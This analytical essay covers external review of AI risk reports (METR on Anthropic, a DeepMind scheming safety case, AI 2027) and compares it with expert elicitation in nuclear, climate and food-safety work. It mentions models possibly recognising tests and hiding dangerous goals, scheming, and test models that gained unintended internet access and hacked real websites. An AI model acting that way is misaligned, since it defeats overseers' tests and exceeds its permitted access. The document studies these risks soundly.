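The two largest objections remained. METR thought Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's tests as tests, which would make good behaviour in them less reassuring. It also thought Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own. Anthropic had sent back its revised report six days after receiving METR's draft, which is long enough to fix an unclear argument but probably not to run the new experiments METR wanted.

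METR judged fifteen claims in that review. It agreed with ten, mostly agreed with four, and was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. METR could still agree that the overall risk was very low, because it also thought the model was unlikely to have such goals. But the size of the risk still depends on the uncertain claim. If there is a 1% chance that the model has dangerous goals, raising the chance that it could hide them from 5% to 50% raises the chance of both from 0.05% to 0.5%. Someone could call either result "very low", so readers can't tell from METR's verdict which is closer to its view.

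Without numbers, readers can't work out the net effect of some of METR's changes of mind. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its own experiments had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse on it than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about the ability that the experiment measured, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors. METR does not say which change was larger.

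METR (2026) also wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is a good reason for confidence, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release the model. To judge whether the release was a reasonable risk, a reader needs METR's estimate without that evidence. An organiser could ask reviewers for two probabilities, one that takes the weeks of public use into account and one that does not.

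Numbers would also help readers compare one report with the next. Anthropic described the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4 and again for the much more capable Opus 4.6, and METR agreed both times. The same phrase could apply to both models even if the risk had grown several times over.

### Sixteen employees and a 50% option

In May, METR's disagreement was mostly about a staff survey. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace even an entry-level researcher at the company and was therefore nowhere near automating research, which made the risk from automated research very low. Most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software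 around it.

Of the sixteen participants, three at first said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

METR found that this was not quite right, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. In fact, fifteen people thought the chance was below 50% and one had not said. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add the word "modest" to the report's description of the software improvements. On that assumption, the updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drops both objections, and METR no longer has a significant objection to how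 Anthropic presented the evidence.

The answer options matter more than the correction. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen people would all have ticked that box whether they each thought the chance was 1% or 45%. The average could be anywhere in between, but a reader who learns that nobody believed the model met the threshold will probably imagine something near the bottom. METR advised Anthropic to add an option such as "<1% chance", or to let people write any percentage. Staff were apparently willing to give figures, since in another part of the same survey they estimated how much the model raised their productivity, with answers from 30% to 700%.

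Some of METR's objections would have remained even if the survey had asked for percentages. The survey's opening told employees that their answers would help the company decide whether to rule out a higher level of danger, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". After its earlier trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people can judge how AI affects their own work.

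The follow-up could also have biased the answers, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on them, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. In the IDEA protocol, people also revise their answers after a discussion, but everyone takes part and the answers stay under code names. Some of the eleven employees who ticked the lowest box might also have misread the question, and a second round for all sixteen would have let them say so.

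METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed with only Anthropic's evidence to go on. METR was also unsure whether ruling out full automation was enough, since AI could still speed up research enormously by running every experiment while humans chose the direction.

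METR recommended percentages to Anthropic but did not use any for its own conclusion. Anthropic said it gave none because the probabilities were hard to assess and its staff had no consensus on a specific likelihood. Reviewers don't need a consensus, because an organiser can publish each person's figure. There are reasonable objections to asking METR for a probability. The figure might attract more attention than the faults METR found, and a company that knew which reviewers tended to give low numbers could hire those reviewers. But even without probabilities, a company can look for reviewers who tend to agree with it, and a published number would at least make a lenient reviewer easier to spot.

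### Six people and a DeepMind safety case

METR never compared its method with a plain reading of the same report. A team that reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case came closer to doing so. DeepMind had argued in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind said a model would need two abilities to do this, a top human's skill at acting unnoticed and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini did not have both.

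*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument by six people, who each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on their draft at the end.

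The reviewers first read the safety case alone, and each wrote down their doubts. They then spent about six weeks on a structured analysis using Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering. The method breaks a case into claims, arguments and evidence, and reviewers look for "defeaters", specific reasons why a step might fail. They also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify using the model.

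After the first reading, the reviewers' combined lists already included many of the doubts they later developed in the structured analysis. All of them saw that the case was incomplete, and those with more experience of AI and safety engineering noticed more. But the first reading was not entirely unstructured, because the team had studied the method the week before and presumably knew what to look for.

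When the reviewers went back to their first lists at the end, they found four significant points that nobody had developed. One was that DeepMind treated scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, although ability may be partial. Another was that the case covered whether Gemini could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. A third was confusion over whether the argument depended on the model's inability or on human oversight. A structured method can direct attention away from good objections as well as towards them, so it makes sense to keep reviewers' first impressions and recheck them later.

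The structured stage was better for objections that take work to establish. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They then looked for cases in which ordinary oversight had failed to stop harm on that scale, even though nobody involved was skilled at acting unnoticed. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

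These examples are less decisive than they look, because Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold and both cases were accidents, whereas DeepMind's case seems to be about a model that means to cause harm. They do show that ordinary oversight can fail badly, which DeepMind had largely ruled out in its argument. The reviewers also read the papers DeepMind had cited as evidence that situational awareness is needed, and found that the papers supported only a weaker claim.

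We can't tell how much of this is due to the method, because the same people spent far longer on the second stage than on the first. They might also have found the CrowdStrike example in six weeks of unstructured work.

Two of the reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence numerically. They used the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a test result supports a claim:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the claim is true) / P(result, if the claim is false)

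Suppose the claim is that a model lacks some ability, and suppose a model without the ability would fail DeepMind's tests 90% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, failure is 18 times as likely when the claim is true, and seeing it should move someone from 50% to about 95% sure of the claim. But if the tests are a poor measure, a model with the ability might fail 60% of the time. The ratio is then 1.5, and the same person should be only 60% sure. Failure on a second test with the same ratio would raise that to 69% if the tests were independent, but would add nothing if the second test were the first in another form.

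The two reviewers found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they did not find the resulting numbers directly useful. The team left such figures out of the paper's main text because the inputs were highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing at all. The team instead judged that the tests gave "moderate" support to the claim that Gemini lacked the two abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, and "weak" support to the claim that it lacked them in real use.

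This is some evidence against asking reviewers for probabilities, but it comes from only two people, and they scored pieces of evidence rather than stating how likely they thought the conclusion was. A reviewer who finds the support for a claim weak may still be 95% sure of it for other reasons, or only 60% sure, and someone deciding whether to use the model would want to know which.

The team would probably reply that numbers should come last. It thought that assessing confidence in the main claim was most valuable once the logic of a case was sound, and DeepMind's case still had gaps, so it did not make that assessment. That is reasonable for a safety case, where modest doubts about several steps can leave little confidence in the whole, as in the seven-component example. It is less convincing for a threat-model report, because the probabilities from Carlsmith's reviewers were useful for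 showing which steps people disputed.

The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe to use, to counter the bias of a developer who wants to show that it is safe. Arguing for one side is a good way to find faults but a poor way to estimate a probability. An organiser who wants both could ask for probabilities after the reviewers have finished arguing that the system is unsafe.

### AI 2027

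*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, had a much looser review. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and humanity may lose control soon afterwards. Its five authors included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who had both reviewed Carlsmith's report. More than a hundred people commented on drafts, but the authors do not seem to have published the comments or asked every commenter for probabilities.

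The supplement on timelines did, however, include numbers from outside forecasters at the company FutureSearch. Their median date for an AI system that could do the work of the best human programmers was in the early 2030s, while the scenario has such a system in March 2027. Readers who found the supplement could see that these forecasters expected slower progress than the scenario described.

Neither the comments nor the forecasts prevented a flaw in the model behind the dates. In June 2025 a physicist writing under a pseudonym published a long critique. One of its targets was a formula for how quickly AI models become able to do longer tasks. In one version, each doubling of task length took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

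5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

Under this formula, AI models can do tasks of unlimited length within about four years, no matter how short the tasks they can do today. A model limited to tasks a thousand times shorter needs about ten more doublings, but still gets there within 50 months. The formula therefore assumes much of what it was supposed to predict. Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the published material, and his group later replaced the forecasting model.

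The flaw suggests that comments and probabilities reveal different things. Readers could see from FutureSearch's later dates that someone disagreed, but someone had to work through the equations to show that part of the model was unsound. The scenario's dates could still be right, since a forecast can be right for bad reasons.

### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report covered an internal model that was more capable than any it had released. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a long blog commentary on the report, says the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review but had not. The commentary mentions that the report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model. At least one of Claude's criticisms matched one of thezvi's, about whether Anthropic's tests stay informative when the company knows what they measure. Even a good review by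 Claude can't replace an independent one, because Anthropic both trained Claude and wrote the report.

Anthropic also corrected an earlier rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In February it had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low", without considering the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. It had left some safety filters off on those platforms, and it now rates the February risk as "low". METR had not reviewed that part of the February report. To catch the omission, a reviewer would have needed to know that the platforms existed, and questions about only the steps in Anthropic's argument would not have covered them. It might have been better to ask reviewers how likely it was that the report had left out an important source of risk.

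The blog commentary is an ad hoc review, but it goes through the August report's argument about misaligned AI claim by claim. Anthropic divides the risk into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in some. It then describes each part as a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

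This is almost a request for numbers, but Anthropic answers in words, calling unknown, widespread misalignment "very unlikely" and saying that people are "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. The commentary accepts the first judgement, with reservations, but rejects the second because people are unlikely to have prepared for misalignment that nobody has noticed.

Invented figures illustrate how much that objection could matter. If "somewhat likely" means that people prevent 60% of the harm, 40% remains, so a critic who thinks they would prevent none of it raises this part of the risk by a factor of 2.5. But if Anthropic means 0.1% by "very unlikely" and the critic takes it to mean 2%, their estimates of this part of the risk differ by a factor of 20. Their agreement on the phrase could therefore hide a larger disagreement than the one they argue about.

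The commentary's broadest objection is to the claim that Anthropic's list of eight pathways to catastrophe is good enough. Having an answer to eight dangers that the company thought of in advance is little evidence about dangers it missed. A reviewer form could ask for the probability that a catastrophe, if one came, would follow none of the eight pathways. The commentary also questions whether Anthropic would notice a model misbehaving. In one set of tests, models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic found out only when it later searched its records. The commentary nevertheless agrees that "low" is a better rating than "very low", the rating that Anthropic's argument supported before the company allowed for uncertainty.

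### How much outsiders could see in 2026

METR also wrote its own risk assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), instead of commenting on a company's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and study unpublished evidence. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its secrets METR could publish. According to METR, no company had editorial control, which made this arrangement more independent than the 2026 reviews that Anthropic could veto.

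Access still varied by subject later in the year. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave outside testers a near-final version to check for some dangers, such as the model acting on its own. It reported no outside check for chemical and biological weapons. Critics who had only the public evidence agreed with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new chemical or biological weapon. But they found the lack of outside assessment highly concerning, partly because Anthropic's conclusion depended on the judgement of a few people. Only three experts had given feedback on chemical weapons. The critics thought an outside assessor should at least see all the unpublished data behind the conclusion and get answers to follow-up questions.

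Companies have some reason to be careful about access. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but every outsider who holds a company's secrets is one more target. A more basic worry is that these reviews took place while everyone agreed the risk was low. One reader of METR's first review thought this kind of access gives a reasonably accurate picture as long as companies don't lie outright, but doubted it would work as well once the risk was large, when a company would be under more pressure and could choose a sympathetic reviewer.

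According to Webull, Anthropic's updated policy lets it divide the review of an unredacted report among several outside reviewers. This limits how much each reviewer learns and lets a biologist review the biology chapter. But splitting the steps of a single argument among different people may leave nobody able to judge the whole. An organiser could multiply the reviewers' answers if each gave a probability for their own step, assuming that the earlier steps held, but would have no way to combine answers like "mostly agree".

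## How have nuclear, climate and food-safety bodies decided when to use formal elicitation?

An engineer designing a nuclear plant needs to know how often the ground will shake hard enough to damage it, and a statement that experts "mostly agree" doesn't provide that number. American nuclear regulators have therefore paid experts to give probabilities since the 1980s. A thorough earthquake study can cost a million dollars or more, so regulators have also had to decide which questions justify one. Climate scientists and food-safety regulators have had to make similar choices.

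### Two studies of the same power plants

A seismic hazard study estimates the probability per year that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. Strong earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that these estimates depend heavily on how experts interpret limited data. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory produced estimates for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission covering all 69 sites with operating reactors east of the Rocky Mountains. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which a group of utilities funded, covered 56 of those sites. Livermore questioned 11 experts about where and how often earthquakes happen, and five about how shaking weakens with distance. EPRI grouped its earthquake specialists into six teams and let its own analysts choose and weight the models of shaking.

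Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, report that the two studies' mean hazard estimates differed significantly for most sites, but that their medians were much closer. One high answer can cause that pattern. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is

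(4 × 0.00001 + 0.001) / 5 = 0.000208

or about 1 in 4,800, which is 21 times what four of the five experts believe.

Something like this seems to have happened at Livermore. One expert's model of shaking, LLNL-AE5, used western US data to predict shaking in the east, and critics questioned how well it fitted eastern records. *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991*, part of a US Energy Department standard, advises against using the results that this model dominated and expresses doubt that Livermore's mean was realistic.

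One expert was not the whole explanation, though. Livermore went back to its experts in 1992 and 1993, and Sobel (1994), in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, describes what changed. Seismologists use a standard formula for the number of earthquakes per year, N, at magnitude m:

log N = a − b × m

In the 1980s Livermore had sent out questionnaires asking for a, for b, and for the uncertainty about each. This caused trouble because changing one value without the other can contradict the earthquake record. Suppose a region's record shows one magnitude-4 earthquake every ten years, and an expert answers a = 3 and b = 1. The formula then gives a magnitude-7 earthquake every 10,000 years. The expert adds that b could be as low as 0.8. If the analysts lower only b, they get a magnitude-7 earthquake every 400 years, but they also get a magnitude-4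 earthquake every 19 months, far more often than the record shows. To match the record, they would also have to lower a to 2.2, which gives a magnitude-7 earthquake every 2,500 years.

In the second round, Livermore's staff interviewed each expert in person. They showed the expert the earthquake record and the curves implied by the earlier answers, then asked directly how many earthquakes to expect at two chosen magnitudes. The experts' preferred values hardly changed, but their uncertainty shrank a great deal. The new answers about earthquake rates and shaking together cut the mean hazard by a factor of 5 to 30 for shaking at a fifth of the strength of gravity, and brought it closer to EPRI's. The answers about rates alone accounted for a factor of five.

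This is unusually good evidence that the wording of a question can distort a risk estimate, because Livermore went back to the same experts and their central views barely changed. The evidence on shaking is weaker. Those answers left the mean unchanged at some sites and lowered it by as much as a factor of ten at others, but the experts had just attended a workshop on the latest research, so some of the change may reflect new science. Removing only LLNL-AE5 would probably have left much of the excess in place.

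Budnitz and colleagues state in their abstract that such studies differ because of procedure, not technical disagreements. Their main text is more cautious. They did not try to trace the errors in either study, and they admit that nobody had found a completely satisfactory explanation for the gap.

### Four levels of study

Budnitz and six colleagues made up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Energy Department and EPRI set up in 1993 so that future studies would be more consistent. The committee defined four levels of study:

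| Level | What the analyst or facilitator does | Who weighs the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the published research | The analyst |
| 2 | Also contacts researchers who hold competing views | The analyst |
| 3 | Also brings those researchers together to debate | The analyst |
| 4 | Leads a panel's discussions and combines its answers | A panel of experts, each giving probabilities |

Only Level 4 is a formal elicitation. At the other levels, experts argue and explain, but the analyst decides what probabilities follow.

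The committee illustrates the choice with a bridge in southeastern Illinois. For an ordinary bridge, an analyst can read earlier hazard studies and ask a colleague to check the work, which might take 10% to 20% of the total effort. With more money, the analyst could telephone a geologist who thinks that large earthquakes strike the nearby Wabash Valley every 250 to 500 years, and ask how geologists estimate the size of the ancient ones. If the bridge is the largest suspension bridge in the Midwest and federal money depends on the answer, the analyst could hold workshops where that geologist must defend the claim against critics. The other questions about the site can stay at Level 1. An organiser therefore chooses a level for each question rather than for the whole study, which saves a lot of money.

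A question gets a higher level of study if it strongly affects the final hazard estimate, is complex and uncertain, and specialists disagree about it. Regulation, public concern, time and money also count. The committee uses these criteria to sort questions into three grades, but it gives no numerical thresholds and does not match grades to levels. A sponsor may choose a cheaper study even for the hardest questions and accept less confidence in the result.

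Most of the 1997 advice concerned Level 4. Later guidance focused more on Level 3, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) draw on what the commission calls extensive recent experience with such studies. When EPRI updated a model of shaking that regulators had already accepted, it used an "enhanced" Level 2 study. Sponsors seem to have found that it was often enough for experts to debate and for one accountable analyst to supply the numbers.

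The committee wanted results that a regulator could defend and that would stay stable for five to ten years unless important new evidence appeared. It did not promise that higher levels would be more accurate. Accuracy would be very hard to demonstrate, since scoring a forecast could take 10,000 years. The committee saw nothing wrong in principle with a modest study by one contractor, and warned that a large panel did not guarantee quality.

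### Asking experts what other experts think

Carlsmith's reviewers gave their own probabilities. Experts on a Level 4 panel do too, but each then estimates the range of views that all informed specialists would hold if they had seen the same evidence. The final result depends on this second answer. In the committee's trial workshops, experts disagreed about which single model of shaking they would use, but their weights were remarkably similar when they had to spread them over all the models.

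The second answer also gives the organiser a way to deal with outliers. Budnitz and colleagues mention an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the damage scale, could occur throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weights would give that view 20%. If only one specialist in a hundred shares it, the committee would give it 1%. With the figures from the earlier example, the mean becomes

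0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0000199

or about 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 4,800.

A lone dissenter can be right, and the committee counts someone as an outlier only if the other panelists and the facilitator also find the person's evidence and reasoning weak. But the committee tells organisers not to bother with an outlier who hardly affects the result, and a very low answer hardly affects a mean. Organisers who follow this advice will question the high outliers and leave the low ones alone, which could push their estimates down.

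### Why reviewers take part from the start

Each study also has peer reviewers, who check the work but don't supply any of its probabilities. They either review a nearly finished draft or comment at each stage of the study. Budnitz and colleagues call late review a gamble, because a serious fault may mean redoing most of the work. For example, a reviewer who saw Livermore's questionnaire before it went out might have asked what would happen when a and b varied separately, while a reviewer at the end could only have pointed out that the means looked high.

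The committee most strongly recommends involving reviewers early when they are checking procedure, meaning how the organisers choose experts, word questions and combine answers. It thinks a late check of the science can be enough on a Level 4 study, because the panelists challenge each other throughout. At the lower levels a single analyst makes all the judgements, so the committee wants reviewers to follow the science closely too.

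Reviewers who help to guide a study may become less willing to criticise it, and the committee accepts this drawback. A sponsor can reduce the problem by adding a late review by people who had no part in the work. Most of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports came late, which is one reason they led to clearer arguments more often than to new experiments.

### The reactor study that had to start again

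The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had learned a similar lesson from NUREG-1150, its study of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants. The study required probabilities for events that no one had observed at full scale, such as molten fuel breaking through a steel vessel, and it relied on expert judgement for many of them. When the commission published a draft in 1987, critics complained that the experts came from too narrow a group, that the methods for questioning them were loose, and that readers could not trace how the study had turned their opinions into numbers.

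Budnitz and colleagues describe one of these judgements, about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The analysts needed to know what internal pressure would burst the building around the reactor, and asked experts to spread their probability over five possible values. According to the 1987 documentation, each reviewer understood the request somewhat differently. The probabilities could express an expert's uncertainty about a single bursting pressure, or an estimate of how often each value would occur if the pressure varied from one accident to the next. The group eventually decided that this variation was small enough to ignore. Almost forty years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's 23% for rapid AI progress had much the same ambiguity.

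For the final version, published in 1990, the study's organisers used formal elicitation only for questions that mattered to the risk and that existing data and models could not settle. They recruited about forty experts from universities, industry and government laboratories and divided them into panels. Specialists in decision analysis trained the experts in giving probabilities. The panels heard presentations on the competing evidence, and the experts then had time to do their own analysis before meeting again to discuss it. Each expert then gave probabilities in a private interview, with written reasons, and the organisers averaged the probabilities with equal weights.

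The final risk estimates differ from the draft's, but nobody can say how much of the change came from better elicitation, because the team had also updated its plant models and added new accident research. The improvement in documentation is easier to see. In 1994, Chibber, Apostolakis and Okrent were able to use three experts' published answers about pressure in the Sequoyah plant's containment building to recalculate the result under different assumptions about how much the experts shared biases.

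### Ice sheets and the official sea-level projections

Computer models of ice sheets are good at predicting some processes, such as surface melting, but much worse at predicting how quickly glaciers could slide or collapse into the sea. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber and colleagues therefore asked 22 specialists to estimate how much Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica could each add to sea level. The specialists gave ranges for 2°C and 5°C of warming. Bamber's team combined the answers using Cooke's method, which gives more weight to people who did better on test questions.

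| Warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets | Rise with a 5% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

The specialists also judged whether large losses in one place would tend to coincide with large losses in another. This matters most for the worst cases. Suppose two ice sheets each have a 5% chance of an extreme loss. The chance of both is 0.25% if the losses are independent and 5% if they always happen together. Bamber and colleagues then added the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers, and found at least a 5% chance that the sea would rise by more than two metres in the warmer case.

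The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research and does not run elicitations, so it only had to decide what to do with these elicited figures. In its 2021 report, it kept them out of the main projection, which includes only processes the IPCC understands with at least medium confidence. For very high emissions, that projection gives a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. The IPCC put the elicited figures in a separate "low confidence" projection, along with a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. On that basis, it warned in its summary for policymakers that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 cannot be ruled out.

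An official conclusion thus included elicited numbers, but only as a warning about the upper end of the range. That is a reasonable compromise, because the main projection is enough for someone planning a beach car park, while someone protecting a nuclear plant from flooding should worry about two metres. But the nuclear plant's planner needs a numerical probability, and "cannot be ruled out" is as vague as Anthropic's "very low".

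### Food safety: a quick estimate before a careful one

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has some of the clearest rules. Its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) describes three formal procedures for use when good data are missing: the Sheffield framework, Delphi and Cooke's method. Assessors first give rough ranges for every uncertain quantity and calculate which quantities affect the answer most. Only those are candidates for formal elicitation, which separate groups then design and run.

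Suppose they want to know how many diseased plants will enter a country next year. They multiply the number of plants arriving by the share that are diseased and the share of diseased plants that inspectors miss. Their rough ranges are:

- plants arriving: 900,000 to 1,100,000
- share diseased: 0.1% to 10%
- share missed: 40% to 60%

The highest possible answer is 183 times the lowest. Knowing exactly what share is diseased would reduce that ratio to less than 2, while knowing exactly what inspectors miss would only reduce it to 122. A careful elicitation of the share diseased could therefore be well worth the money, but one of what inspectors miss would be mostly a waste.

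EFSA's 2018 guidance on uncertainty adds a lighter option for less important quantities. The scientists still write down a precise question and give their own judgements before discussing them, but they do it among themselves with fewer formalities. In an emergency, they can list the main uncertainties and judge their combined effect in a single step. Routine assessments may need no elicitation, because the standard method already allows for uncertainty, for example by setting the safe dose for people at a hundredth of a dose that did not harm animals.

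### The common rule, and where AI differs

Nuclear and food-safety bodies reserve formal elicitation for questions that data cannot settle and whose answers could change an assessment's conclusion. In 1996, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote guidance on nuclear waste disposal that suggests considering formal elicitation if data are not reasonably obtainable, if uncertainties are large and matter to whether a site meets the rules, if more than one model fits the evidence, or if someone has to judge whether an assumption is cautious enough. The IPCC has no equivalent rule, but it has also used elicited numbers where its models were weakest.

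The rule works best when people agree on the structure of the calculation. EFSA's scientists can find the most important quantity because nobody disputes that they should multiply those three. Seismologists argue about the inputs to their calculation more than about its form. Some reviewers of Carlsmith's report disputed the structure itself. Soares replaced the six premises with three, and Lifland thought the report should have asked what it would take to become safe. A rough calculation can still show which of Carlsmith's premises affects his total most, but that result matters little to a reviewer who rejects the premises.

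Livermore's staff could also check an expert's answers against about 300 years of historical earthquakes, 30 to 40 years of instrument readings, and a formula relating how often small and large earthquakes occur. If an expert's figures implied far too many small earthquakes, the staff could tell the expert immediately. AI developers have records of small incidents too, but nobody has a tested formula for how often incidents of that kind grow into a loss of human control. The difference is partly one of degree, because Budnitz and colleagues concede that scientists did not understand the sources or mechanisms of earthquakes well along much of the US eastern seaboard.

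It is also harder to decide whose views an AI panel should represent. The seismic committee could ask what informed earth scientists think because people broadly agree on who they are. In the persuasion tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', so an organiser's choice of whom to count as informed would largely determine the answer. Nearly every premise in an AI threat model is contentious, important and short of data, so the tests that let seismologists avoid most of the expense of formal elicitation would save an AI organiser very little.

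## When is the extra cost justified?

An organiser reviewing an AI threat model can seldom save money by using formal elicitation for only a few premises, so the choice is usually whether to use it for the whole review. Recruiting a panel and taking it through several rounds takes months, but a reviewer who has already read the report can write down a probability for each premise in a few minutes. The expense of a panel is therefore no reason to leave probabilities off a form that reviewers are already filling in.

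### What reviews have cost

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, say that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months and that each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The other rows of the table describe actual reviews and panels.

| Review | People | Duration | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comments on Carlsmith's draft | Whoever volunteered | No set period | Nothing beyond the commenters' time |
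| METR on Anthropic's automated-research chapter | Not published | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | Not published |
| Review of DeepMind's safety case | Six, about a day a week each | Three months | About four person-months |
| SaferAI's ransomware panel | Nine specialists, plus organisers | Eight weeks | About $10,000 |
| Superforecasters on Carlsmith's report | 21 at first, others later | September 2022 to May 2023 | Part of a $231,000 contract |
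| Typical three-round Delphi study | Varies | Three to four months | Experts' hourly fees, plus organisers' time |

These figures cover different kinds of work. SaferAI spent $10,000 on estimates for one of its nine scenarios, or about $200 for each of the fifty quantities the panel estimated. The total presumably leaves out much of its own staff's time.

By late April, METR had spent seven weeks reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's report and had concluded that it agreed with the rating. If each team member had also written down a probability, the review would have taken a few minutes longer. Agreeing on a single figure for the whole team would have required a meeting. The extra work is greater when a report argues in loose prose, because someone first has to restate its steps as claims precise enough to assign probabilities to. Carlsmith had already done this for his own report, so his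 reviewers could give their probabilities right away.

### Working out what a review is worth

Economists use the term "value of information" for how much a decision is expected to improve if you learn something before making it. Suppose the town would lose $1 billion if the dam collapsed, and could remove the danger completely by strengthening the dam for $30 million. The work costs 3% of the loss it prevents, so it is worth doing only if the chance of collapse is above 3%. The engineer's estimate in the report is 1%, so the town leaves the dam alone.

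The council is considering a review. It thinks there is a 10% chance that reviewers will find something that raises the estimate to 6%. The possible later estimates have to average out at today's 1%, so in the other 90% of cases the estimate must fall to

(1% − 0.1 × 6%) / 0.9 = 0.44%

If the estimate falls to 0.44%, the town still does nothing, and the review has made no difference. If it rises to 6%, the town spends $30 million to avoid an expected loss of $60 million, and is $30 million better off. The value of the review is

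0.1 × (6% − 3%) = 0.3% of the loss, or $3 million.

Now suppose that strengthening the dam costs $100 million, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of failure is above 10%. The same reviewers might make the same discovery and raise the estimate sixfold, but it would still be below 10%. The town would do nothing, as it would have without the review, so the review would have no value for this decision.

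A review can also save the town from unnecessary work. If the report's estimate had been 5%, the council would have gone ahead with the $30 million project. A review with an even chance of moving that estimate to 1% or 9% would let the town cancel half the time, so it would be worth 0.5 × (3% − 1%) = 1% of the loss, or $10 million.

A structured review should be compared with the cheaper review it would replace. If a panel had a 10% chance of finding the problem and emailed comments had an 8% chance, the comments alone would be worth $2.4 million and the panel would add $600,000. Nobody has measured this difference for a threat-model report, so an organiser has to guess it. The organiser should also allow for the chance that the panel finishes too late or the council doesn't act on its findings. If the panel has an 80% chance of finishing before the council votes, and the council has a 50%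 chance of acting on what it hears, the panel's value falls from $3 million to $1.2 million.

The stakes in a catastrophe are so large that review fees hardly matter. Suppose the loss is $1 trillion, the figure in Carlsmith's fourth premise. A review that cost as much as the whole $231,000 contract would then pay for itself if it had a 1 in 130,000 chance of moving the estimate from 1% to 6%. The same calculation would justify almost any study, so it is little help in choosing between them. Experts' time and the weeks left before a decision are scarcer than money.

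The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' estimates are accurate. Suppose they tend to exaggerate, and the true risk is 2% when they say 6%. The town then spends $30 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million. With a 10% chance of that happening, the review costs the town $1 million on average, before fees. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers from SaferAI's cyberattack models yet. For now, a panel like theirs is probably more useful for identifying what to investigate than for deciding whether to act.

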